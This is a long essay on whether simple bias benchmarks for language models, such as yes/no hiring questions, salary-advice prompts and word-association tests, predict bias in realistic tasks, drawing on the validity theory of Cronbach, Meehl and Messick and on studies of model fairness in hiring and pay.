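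Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of advice in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. In each prompt, a user states one fact about themselves, such as being female, Hispanic or a refugee. The user is applying for a junior or senior specialist job in one of five fields in Denver, and asks what base salary to request as an opening figure. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times on four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini.

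The models' salary advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women or refugees and expatriates. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences at the usual 5% threshold. In some cases the models advised women to ask for substantially less than men, and they tended to suggest the highest salaries to expatriates and mostly lower ones to refugees.

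In the same paper's knowledge test, the models answered multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects after an instruction such as "You are a female". Their accuracy differed significantly in only 5 of 720 comparisons. In a third test, the user gave an answer to one of these questions, mentioned being male or female, and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the gender difference was significant, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that pay gaps reveal bias better than knowledge benchmarks do.

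The contrast is real, but it has several possible causes. A multiple-choice question has a correct answer, so a demographic cue has little room to change the result, whereas no single salary is correct. The knowledge test also assigned the identity to the model, while the salary test assigned it to the user. Finally, the paper compares counts of statistically significant differences, which depend on the size of the gaps, how much the answers vary, and how often the researchers repeat the question. A safer conclusion is that a good result on the knowledge test is no reason to expect equal salary advice.

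Sorokovikova and colleagues also combined the traits with the highest average figures into one user, a male Asian expatriate, and those with the lowest into another, a female Hispanic refugee. The man got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 comparisons. This is closer to a worst case than to a typical one, because the researchers chose the traits for their extreme averages. They acknowledge that few people would mention so many traits in one question, but argue that a chatbot with a memory may already have learned them from earlier conversations.

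The test's task is close to real use, but its materials and the form of its answer are less so. The prompt requires a dollar figure with no explanation and leaves out the applicant's qualifications, whereas a real user might paste in a job advertisement and get a range with reasons. If the reasons showed that the range was based on an average, for instance, she could decide to ask for more.

More recent work still finds gaps. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) examined the salary advice of four models. In 6,000 queries that stated the person's gender, being male raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408. In a second experiment, which used only names and ran 20,000 queries per model, all four models recommended more for men, with gaps from $1,594 to $15,915. The researchers emphasise the consistent direction over the overall average, which depends on how much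 weight each model gets. For a user, the spread matters at least as much, since the largest gap was about ten times the smallest.

Accuracy tests won't necessarily detect this problem. PulseAugur's *OpenAI's ChatGPT helps workers close wage gap with 3M daily queries*, an AI-written news summary, mentions that OpenAI has introduced WorkerBench, a benchmark of how accurately ChatGPT reports wage data. In the bookkeeping example, an accuracy benchmark that asked about Mark and Maria by name would rank model A above model B. The benchmark would provide useful information about the models' forecasts, but a high score would not make the figure good advice.

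None of these studies links a model's salary figure to the pay an employer later offered or an applicant later requested. Nghiem and colleagues come closest, but they compare averages for whole occupations and don't track what happened to individuals who received the advice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* calls its own evidence that ChatGPT gives workers better information "early, suggestive". So the salary tests show what some models advise, but not how much money that advice costs anyone.

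### Ratings of real applications

Hiring ratings are closer than salary predictions to the decision about whom to hire. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had models rate real applications for teaching jobs at a large public school district in Texas. They obtained the applications through a public records request and used those from the 801 applicants who had provided both a résumé and video answers to interview questions.

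The model received the job description, the applicant's résumé and an interview transcript. It summarised the applicant's qualifications, scored their experience, professionalism and fit from 1 to 5, and then gave an overall rating from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers analysed only the overall rating. They asked for the rest because models tend to give better answers when they write out their reasoning first.

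Gaebler and colleagues ran a correspondence experiment, which compares responses to applications that differ only in a demographic signal. They made eight versions of each real file, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. They changed the name, title and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random, and removed details such as a mention of a husband. When asked to identify the race and gender of these applicants, the models usually gave the intended answers more than 90% of the time.

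All eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated women somewhat higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones, though the differences were smaller for the two Mistral models. The paper calls the disparities moderate; they were no more than roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from one applicant to another. If it were 0.8 points, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would be 0.08 points on the five-point scale.

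Employers often have only a résumé at the first stage of hiring, so the researchers repeated the test without the interview transcripts. The result barely changed, and women and minority applicants still got moderately higher ratings. The pattern also held when the researchers reworded the prompt, dropped the written summary, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. They ran all these checks only on GPT-3.5, so it is less clear how stable the other models' ratings were.

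Later studies agree more about gender than about race. The published article, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Like Tamkin and colleagues, it suggests that training intended to correct bias may be the cause. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reports that the study covered 11 models and that the differences were often just a few percentage points. A larger experiment, which its researchers describe in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, used about 361,000 fictitious résumés and found that leading models also favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

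The ratings and the salaries therefore point in opposite directions on gender, much as the hiring choices and salaries did in the study by Nghiem and colleagues. A question about merit may trigger what the models learned about avoiding discrimination, while a question about money may draw on what they learned about who earns what. None of these studies tested this explanation. But a researcher who measured only salaries and one who measured only ratings could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model disadvantages women, even if both measured correctly.

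Gaebler and colleagues' materials are much more realistic than a one-paragraph description or a bare name. But the output they analysed is a single digit, and they did not study the summaries, which a recruiter would probably read. They say it is hard to tell how well the ratings reflect qualifications, though on informal inspection the top-rated candidates generally had more experience and gave more polished answers. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants, and they did not compare the ratings with whom it hired.

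## What must be shown before a simple test can stand in for a real outcome?

A test can be completely artificial and still be useful, as long as somebody has checked what it predicts. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an employer who has workers manipulate blocks. He doesn't care whether they can handle blocks, but the score may predict something he does care about.

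The yes/no hiring question is a kind of block test. Suppose a researcher describes 1,000 invented applicants to a model, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and asks whether the applicant should get an offer. The model says yes to 60% of the men and 55% of the women. She could make several claims about this five-point gap, and by Cronbach and Meehl's categories each needs different evidence:

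| What she claims | Kind of validity | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who use this model will interview fewer women | Predictive | Models with larger gaps later lead recruiters to interview fewer women |
| This question can replace a slow ranking test | Concurrent | The two tests agree closely when she gives both to the same models at about the same time |
| The model treats men and women differently on the questions employers ask | Content | Her questions are a systematic sample of the ones employers ask |
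| The model has a gender bias in hiring | Construct | The gap fits the other results that such a bias should produce |

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant demand that researchers copy the tasks people give to models, which is a way to get content validity, and that they prove a proxy predicts real outcomes, which establishes predictive validity.

The claim that the model has a gender bias in hiring is the hardest to support, because no single result can settle it. Cronbach and Meehl explain why with an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation. But if a psychologist says it measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. The psychologist then needs more evidence, such as scores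 that correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but hardly at all with social class or career plans.

The five-point gap has other possible explanations too. The women's names on the researcher's list might sound older than the men's, in which case she may have found a bias about age. If the bias is about gender, the gap should also appear with a different list of names, with pronouns as the only cue, and in rankings. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of relations that a theory predicts for a construct its *nomological network*. If such predictions keep failing, the researcher has to give up her claim or at least narrow it.

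Some earlier results cast doubt on whether "gender bias in hiring" is a single construct. GPT-3.5 favoured white women's names when it chose whom to hire, but often recommended lower salaries for them than for white men. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two tests of one construct don't agree as expected, we can't tell from the correlation whether the fault is in one of the tests or in the construct. Here the problem is probably the construct. A model's bias in hiring and its bias in pay may be separate properties, in which case no single yes/no score could represent both.

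### Proxies for proxies

Interviews are slow and expensive to study, so a researcher may rely on indirect evidence. She might show that the yes/no gap correlates with a gap in the models' rankings, cite someone else's evidence that rankings correlate with interviews, and conclude that the yes/no gap predicts interviews. Cronbach and Meehl accept an inference of this kind only where the two tests correlate so highly that neither has much reliable variation of its own.

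The arithmetic supports them. If the yes/no gap correlates with the ranking gap at $r_1$, and the ranking gap correlates with the interview gap at $r_2$, then the correlation between the yes/no gap and the interview gap can lie anywhere between these two limits:

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With both correlations at 0.7, the correlation between the yes/no gap and interviews can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so the yes/no gap could predict interviews perfectly or not at all. If $r_1$ rises to 0.95 and the other correlation stays at 0.7, the range narrows to between 0.44 and 0.89. The range is wide at 0.7 because a correlation of that size accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranking gaps (0.7² = 0.49), and interviews may depend on the other half. For example, the yes/no gap might track how a model orders candidates in the middle of the list, while recruiters phone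 only the top five.

The outcome may also be a poor measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Such a rating is no better a standard than the test. Interview invitations have the same weakness as a measure of the model's bias, because a recruiter who already prefers men may invite fewer women whatever the model's output. But they are a good measure of harm, since losing an interview hurts the applicant. The researcher therefore has to decide whether to measure the model's bias or the harm.

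A test can eventually become a better measure than the standard that first justified it. People could trust early thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and replaced it as the standard. A yes/no test could conceivably become a better measure of a model's bias than a noisy count of interviews, but it would first have to agree with such a count.

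### Validity for a particular claim

Samuel Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, not of the test itself. For example, a five-point gap can be good evidence that a model's answers change with the name but poor evidence that recruiters will interview fewer women. Whether Discrim-Eval is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

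Messick describes two threats to a score's meaning. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test is too narrow to cover the whole construct. For example, a yes/no question misses competition between candidates and the wording of summaries. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means something other than the construct changes the score, as when a test of subject knowledge is so hard to read that it penalises poor readers. The stray wording changes that Christian and Mazor found in Discrim-Eval are a clear example.

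Realistic tests can have both problems. Messick says irrelevant variance matters especially in "authentic" simulations of real tasks, because a rich context contains many clues that people may respond to for the wrong reasons. A whole résumé likewise gives a model far more to react to than one paragraph does. If a researcher signals race by changing the applicant's college, and the new college is also less prestigious, her ranking test can't separate the effect of race from the effect of prestige.

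Realistic tasks also take longer, so a study can usually include fewer of them. Messick describes a conflict between examining a task in depth and covering enough tasks to generalise from. Gaebler and colleagues used complete applications, all for teaching jobs in one district, whereas Tamkin and colleagues covered 70 kinds of decision with only a paragraph for each.

Messick demands less than Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant in one respect, because he doesn't require any particular form of evidence. If a study of real outcomes isn't feasible, because the samples are too small or the outcome data too unreliable, a researcher can rely more on other evidence, as long as she makes a compelling argument from it. This is reasonable for a developer who tests loan decisions before any bank uses the model. But it doesn't help much with the claim that recruiters will interview fewer women, since that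 is a forecast that only data on actual interviews can confirm.

Messick also counts the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity. Suppose an employer buys a model because its yes/no decisions show no gender gap, and women then lose interviews because the model ranks them lower. The test didn't measure ranking, so this harm counts against using it to choose a model. If women had lost interviews for reasons unrelated to any flaw in the test, Messick would treat that as a problem of social policy.

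### From psychological tests to fairness

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to research on fairness in computer systems. They argue that many of the harms discussed in that research come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement. Their best example is from American healthcare, where models select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict the cost of care rather than the need for it.

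Cost can be a poor proxy for medical need because it also depends on who gets care. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access to treatment. Jacobs and Wallach report that in one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. The researchers found the fault by comparing the model's predictions with patients' health, a measure the model did not use. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

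A model of this kind could forecast costs very accurately for patients it had never seen, which computer scientists would normally count as success. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from predictive validity, which concerns relevant outcomes outside the measure itself. The yes/no question can fail in the same way, because the researcher might find a five-point gap among her first 1,000 applicants and again among 1,000 new ones, and still know nothing about interviews.

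Scores must still be repeatable. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. A score this unstable can't predict anything well. The Discrim-Eval reimplementation by Guey and colleagues has the same problem, because the models ranked in roughly opposite orders on two halves of the test. Changing the prompt format can also change the results.

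Agreement between tests can also be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach say that checking a measure against others that nobody has validated can produce "a false sense of security". For example, different scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending would probably agree if they all used arrests to stand for crimes. Two yes/no hiring tests might likewise agree just because the model says yes to almost everyone. The ranking test would be a more informative comparison because it doesn't use the yes/no format.

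Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to generative AI and separate four things that researchers tend to run together. In the hiring case they look like this:

| Level | The yes/no hiring test |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people might mean by "gender bias in hiring" |
| Systematised concept | A definition, such as "recommending a woman less often than an equally qualified man" |
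| Measurement instrument | The 1,000 descriptions, the two lists of names and the rule for counting answers |
| Measurement | A gap of five percentage points |

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a factually true generalisation counts. Without a precise definition of hiring bias, it would be unclear whether a five-point gap in favour of women counts as bias, or whether a gap matters when the applicants differ in experience.

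Writing the definition down also lets more people argue about it. A job-seeker may have useful objections to how a test defines "equally qualified", but she is unlikely to discover them by reading scoring code. Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context, and that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence. So evidence from software jobs would not automatically apply to nursing.

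Researchers rarely check this much. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

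Most of these benchmarks measure what models can do, so the percentages may differ for bias tests. But Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This prompt is measuring &lt;mask&gt;*, found similar problems when they examined 90 bias tests. The designers often didn't state clearly what they were measuring, or measured something that didn't match their stated aim.

A test can mislead if its questions are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics benchmarks that reuse questions from an exam students sit without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so good results would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Discrim-Eval is similar because its designers asked for cases that lean towards yes. Its results may not carry over to a job with 200 applicants, most of whom will be rejected.

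### EcoLevels

Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan propose EcoLevels, a procedure for matching a test to its purpose. A researcher first writes down a narrow question, then decides what kind of model behaviour would answer it, and only then picks a test. By their definition, a pronoun test is ecologically valid for a question about pronouns, even if the test looks artificial.

They sort tests into three levels:

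- *Associations* are links between concepts that don't depend on a particular task. A researcher might have a model fill in "he" or "she" in a sentence about the most empathetic person someone has ever seen.
- *Task-dependent decisions* have a defined task and a clear outcome in an artificial setting. In one test, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the model has to say who is bad at maths.
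- *Naturalistic output* is what a model produces when someone gives it the sort of request that real users make, such as writing a reference letter.

The yes/no hiring question is hard to place in EcoLevels. Morehouse and colleagues list under naturalistic output a test that supplies a résumé and asks if it suits a job category, "Yes" or "No", and another that asks for a rating from 1 to 100. However, a yes/no question about an applicant in an invented paragraph looks like a task-dependent decision. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant would call yes/no answers and ratings unrealistic, though that depends on how the employer uses the model. The EcoLevels label is therefore not enough to decide whether a yes/no test is realistic enough for a given use, and Morehouse and colleagues describe the levels as parts of a continuum.

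The framework is more useful for its predictions. It draws on the *correspondence principle*, a finding from psychology that a measure predicts an outcome best when the two are equally specific. Yes/no questions about nurses' résumés should predict how a model will treat applicants for nursing jobs better than an average over 70 assorted decisions about mortgages, visas and dates. But the broad average should be better than the nursing questions at predicting how the model treats women across the whole economy.

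Morehouse and colleagues also make four predictions about language models, which they offer as hypotheses for others to test:

1. Tests of similar constructs will correlate more strongly within a level than between levels.
2. Association tests will match real-world statistics most closely, such as the share of women in each occupation.
3. Results will differ most between models on tests that developers are likely to have trained against, such as those about elections or job applications.
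4. Bias will be weaker for prominent categories and high-stakes settings, such as gender in hiring, than for less prominent ones, such as weight or disability.

If the prediction about levels is right, a yes/no question about a résumé should be a better stand-in for a ranking task than a word-pairing test. But the prediction depends on training affecting all the tests within a level in much the same way. A developer could train a model to give equal yes/no answers about job applicants without ever checking its summaries, and then two tests at the same level would give different results.

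Researchers can validate a proxy by correlating it with a real outcome across models only if the models differ. If every model pairs John with surgeon and Emily with nurse to about the same extent, researchers can't use the pairing test to predict which models will rank women lower. Results on hiring tests should vary more between models, because developers have presumably intervened there to different degrees.

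### How to run a validation study

To support her claim that recruiters will interview fewer women, the researcher should choose which outcome to measure before she sees any results. It could be the difference in interview rates between men and women with identical résumés when recruiters use a model's rankings and summaries to fill office jobs.

She then needs many models, because each one gives her only one yes/no gap and one interview gap to compare. She assigns recruiters to models at random, so that no model looks bad because it got the most biased recruiters. Another group of recruiters works without a model, so she can measure how large the interview gap would be without one. She could also correlate the two gaps across occupations within one model. An employer could use that result to see which jobs to worry about with that model, but not to decide which of two models to buy.

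With one pair of numbers per model, she can estimate the correlation. A standard approximation gives the number of models she needs for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

The function artanh stretches the scale of correlations so that their sampling error is roughly the same everywhere on it. For a true correlation of 0.5 it equals 0.549, and she needs about 29 models. Stronger correlations need fewer:

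| True correlation | Models needed | Chance that the model with the larger yes/no gap also has the larger interview gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 85 | 60% |
| 0.5 | about 29 | 67% |
| 0.7 | about 13 | 75% |
| 0.9 | about 7 | 86% |

The percentages apply to two models picked at random and assume that the two gaps follow a joint normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, an employer who buys the model with the smaller yes/no gap makes the wrong choice a third of the time. This is better than chance, but not accurate enough to justify skipping the ranking test.

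Twenty-nine models are enough to detect such a correlation but not to measure it precisely. If the researcher observes a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. With ten models, the number that Guey and colleagues tested, she would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, so failing to detect one would be weak evidence that none exists. The formula also treats the models as independent. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so 29 models from five companies provide less information than 29 independent models would.

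The interviews are the most expensive part of the study. If recruiters interview about 30% of applicants, measuring one model's interview gap with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 2,100 decisions, or roughly 61,000 for 29 models. Even 29 models may be too few. If the models' true gaps also have a standard deviation of two points, half of the variation in the measured gaps is noise. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.35, and detecting it would take about 60 models. Using the models' own rankings as the outcome would save most of this money, but it would show only that one test predicts another.

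Software faults can ruin the study without anybody noticing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe several from their own work measuring how much benchmark scores changed when they edited the questions. For two benchmarks, one kind of edit never reached the scored prompts because the scoring code did not read the field that contained it. A check against an older part of the code had suggested that this happened less than 2% of the time. If the same fault affected a name swap, the model would read about the same applicant twice and appear perfectly fair. The researcher should therefore inspect the exact text that each model receives.

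Even when the correlation is high, a model that shows no gap on the yes/no test can also still cause harm. Suppose every model's interview gap is four points larger than its yes/no gap. The correlation is perfect, but a model with no yes/no gap still puts women four points behind in interviews. So the researcher has to report the line that predicts the interview gap from the yes/no gap, along with its errors.

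She should then keep that line fixed and use it to predict interview gaps for new models and for other jobs, such as nursing. Her correlation, like Brunswik's for the sizes of objects, could fall sharply when the range narrows, for example if newer models all have small gaps. Training could also weaken the correlation. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork and coaching that improves only the test score. If developers train their models on yes/no hiring questions, the gap may disappear from the answers but remain in the rankings. Relying on a correlation from last year's models would then make this year's models seem less biased than they are.

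### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

All this effort makes sense only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about recruiters. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that critics of artificial experiments often assume such an aim where there was none. An experimenter may instead want to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Calder, Phillips and Tybout took a similar position on consumer research in *Beyond External Validity* (1983), where they considered external validity relatively less important than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory.

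This defence applies to much of the work on yes/no questions. If a developer says that its model ignores gender, a reliable five-point gap between applicants who differ only in gender proves the developer wrong, even though no employer would ask the question that way. The result shows that the model can treat men and women differently, which is a good reason to test its rankings.

A test of a theory about what causes bias also doesn't need to predict real outcomes. To test Tamkin and colleagues' idea that anti-bias training overgeneralises, a researcher could compare a model's yes/no answers before and after such training. If the answers didn't shift in favour of women and minorities, that would be evidence against the idea, at least for that model. A bare question may even work better here than a realistic résumé, because it has fewer details that could confuse the result.

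Mook adds that a test's artificiality can strengthen a generalisation from it. If a language model favours men even when the prompt is obviously about gender discrimination, it seems unlikely to be fairer when gender is less noticeable, but this still needs checking.

The defence doesn't cover claims about how large or how common a harm is. A yes/no test may be enough to show that a model can favour men, but showing that employers who use it will interview 5% fewer women requires data on interviews. The defence also doesn't cover the claim that one model is safer than another for recruiters, since that depends on how the two compare in the recruiters' own task. Adding a company name and a job advertisement to the yes/no question wouldn't be enough to support either claim. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues about laboratory studies of aggression that what people take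 a situation to mean matters more than how realistic it looks, and that whether a result generalises is an empirical question.

Simple tests give the weakest support to claims that a model is unbiased. A near-zero gap doesn't rule out bias, although one clear gap is enough to show that bias can occur.

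## Do scores on simple tests predict bias in longer tasks?

Researchers have compared simple bias tests with more realistic ones since before ChatGPT. Few of these comparisons are about hiring, but like the yes/no question about an invented applicant, they raise the problem of whether a score on a simple test shows which model will do less harm in a longer task.

### Word embeddings

Older language software often stored each word as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. In many embeddings, male words are closer to words about careers and female words are closer to words about family. A popular measure of this is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word $w$, it calculates how much closer $w$ is to a set of career words $A$ than to a set of family words $B$:

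$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The cosine, cos, is higher when two lists of numbers are more alike. The WEAT score is the average of $s$ over male words minus its average over female words, divided by the standard deviation of $s$. Its inventors wanted to show that embeddings contain the associations psychologists had found in people. Other researchers later used it to predict how biased a system would be, without checking that its predictions were accurate.

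*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) checked whether scores on simple tests predict bias in two applications. (Goldfarb-Tarrant later co-wrote the criticism of accept/reject tests.) One application works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the farmer is screaming, but a biased system may link "she" to the nurse. The other application detects hate speech, and may detect it better when it targets men than when it targets women.

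The researchers trained embeddings and made them more or less biased, either by removing some sentences from the training data or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. Each time, they measured the WEAT score and the application's performance gap between groups. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, they found no correlation between the two that held in all conditions.

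The paper's title is a little too strong, because some conditions did show a correlation. With one type of embedding, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias in the pronoun task, but the correlation disappeared with another type. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected this task to give the clearest result because both it and WEAT use common career words. In English hate-speech detection, the correlation was positive with one way of changing the bias and negative with the other.

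A later re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), took the words for WEAT from the application tests themselves, so that both measured the same bias. WEAT scores then correlated moderately to highly with bias in the pronoun task, but still little or not at all with bias in hate-speech detection. Even in the pronoun task, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero, which indicates no bias, produced a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

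### BERT and GPT-2

Two years later, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, made the same kind of comparison on 19 language models, mostly versions of BERT and GPT-2. They used two association tests, one based on embeddings and one that measured how likely a model was to complete a phrase like "The woman is" with a pleasant or unpleasant word. They compared the results with false alarms in toxicity and hate-speech detection, and with the sentiment and toxicity of text the models wrote from Wikipedia prompts. For every test, a model's bias score was the variance of its results across groups.

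The 24 correlations for gender, race and religion ranged from −0.58 to 0.73 and averaged about 0.01. Some rose when the tests matched each other more closely. When Cao and colleagues replaced the embedding test's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with toxicity in the models' writing rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender but stayed at 0.41 for race.

Simple tests may predict bias in longer tasks poorly partly because scores on the longer tasks can depend heavily on a model's settings. When the researchers raised the setting that controls how random GPT-2's writing is, the share of sentences that their software classified as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

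*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), by Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, also had mixed results. They trained five models to guess people's occupations from biographies, and compared the bias in those guesses with scores on several simpler tests. Scores on one version of WEAT correlated strongly with that bias, while scores on CrowS-Pairs, one of the stereotype tests with vague definitions, correlated less.

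These older models needed *fine-tuning*, which is further training for a particular task, before they were useful, and fine-tuning can add its own bias. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed et al., 2022) found that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards, and that biases in the fine-tuning data explained the discrimination better. Recruiters who use a chatbot normally don't fine-tune it, so the same model would answer a yes/no question and write their summaries. That gives some reason to expect results on simple and longer tests to be more closely related for chatbots than for the older models.

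### Forty occupations and three kinds of writing

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) examined whether scores on simple tests predict bias in longer tasks. They call standard bias benchmarks "trick tests" because the scenarios are contrived and don't resemble anything people do with a model. One example is guessing whether a girl or a boy is better at maths.

Their simplified test comes from BIG-bench, a public collection of benchmarks. They gave a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and recorded two probabilities: that the next word would be one of 11 male words, such as "he" or "boy", and that it would be one of 11 female words. They rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. They did this for 40 occupations, 20 held mostly by men and 20 mostly by women.

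They then had the models do three longer tasks for the same 40 occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the job
- a *user persona*, a short sketch of an imaginary customer that product designers use
- a very short paragraph for someone learning English

The researchers generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. For each occupation $o$, this gave a proportion of male texts $p^m_o$ and of female texts $p^f_o$. They also calculated the proportion that matched the majority gender in the occupation, $p^s_o$, and the proportion that went against it, $p^a_o$. With $O$ occupations, the three bias scores are:

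$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left|p^m_o - p^f_o\right| \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left(p^m_o - p^f_o\right) \qquad \text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left(p^s_o - p^a_o\right)$$

For the short test, the same formulas use the probabilities of male and female words. Despite its name, the neutrality score is higher for a less neutral model. Three invented models that write only about carpenters and nurses show how the scores differ:

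| | Carpenters who are men | Nurses who are men | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A follows stereotypes, while model B writes about men whatever the job. A skew score would miss model A's bias and a stereotype score would miss model B's.

Lum and colleagues tested nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. All of them are now long outdated. The short test needs next-word probabilities, which weren't available for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so only seven models entered the main comparison. These are the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task:

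| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. A negative correlation means the models that looked more biased on the short test tended to be less biased in the longer task.

The researchers also asked what would happen if someone used the short test to choose the least biased model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, it picked the middle one, and only three of the nine scores on the longer tasks agreed, which is the number expected by chance. Among all seven models, its choices matched none of the nine. A random choice would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time if the nine comparisons were independent. For skew and stereotype, the paper also counts the lowest score as the least biased even if it is negative, so a model that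 wrote about women in every job would rank as the least biased on skew.

### What seven models can show

Seven models are far too few to show that the short test doesn't work. With seven models, a correlation of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.80, so the short test could be useless, misleading or quite good. A rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

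The nine correlations are better evidence than one, but not nine times better, because they all come from the same seven models, which belong to just two families. The study needed more models. Generating more texts wouldn't have helped much, because each model already wrote at least 1,200 per task, which makes the standard error of its skew score less than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Lum and colleagues write in one place that standard benchmarks "do not predict" the realistic evaluations, and in another that there is not yet evidence to justify using the benchmarks as proxies. The second description fits the data much better. It is still a serious criticism, because a developer who advertises a lower benchmark score as progress on bias needs some evidence that the benchmark predicts bias in use.

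The choice of short test also limits the conclusion. Few sentences continue "accountant is" with "he" or "boys", so the test probably compares two very small probabilities. When the researchers reworded the prompts for the Llama 2 models, scores on the short test changed more than scores within any of the longer tasks. Yes/no questions about applicants, which a model can at least answer sensibly, may predict bias in longer tasks better or worse than this test does.

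The longer tasks are closer to real use than the phrase "accountant is", but their results are still proxies for harm. Lum and colleagues chose the tasks from media reports about how people use chatbots but did not validate them for realism. They say an English teacher shouldn't choose a model based on these results alone. They also didn't study whether the stories affect what children believe about jobs.

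### A general bias score

The three longer tasks barely predicted one another either. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises. So a teacher and a product designer who each want the least biased model might need different ones, even though both care about gender and occupations. These low correlations also don't support the EcoLevels prediction that tests within a level correlate more strongly than tests at different levels.

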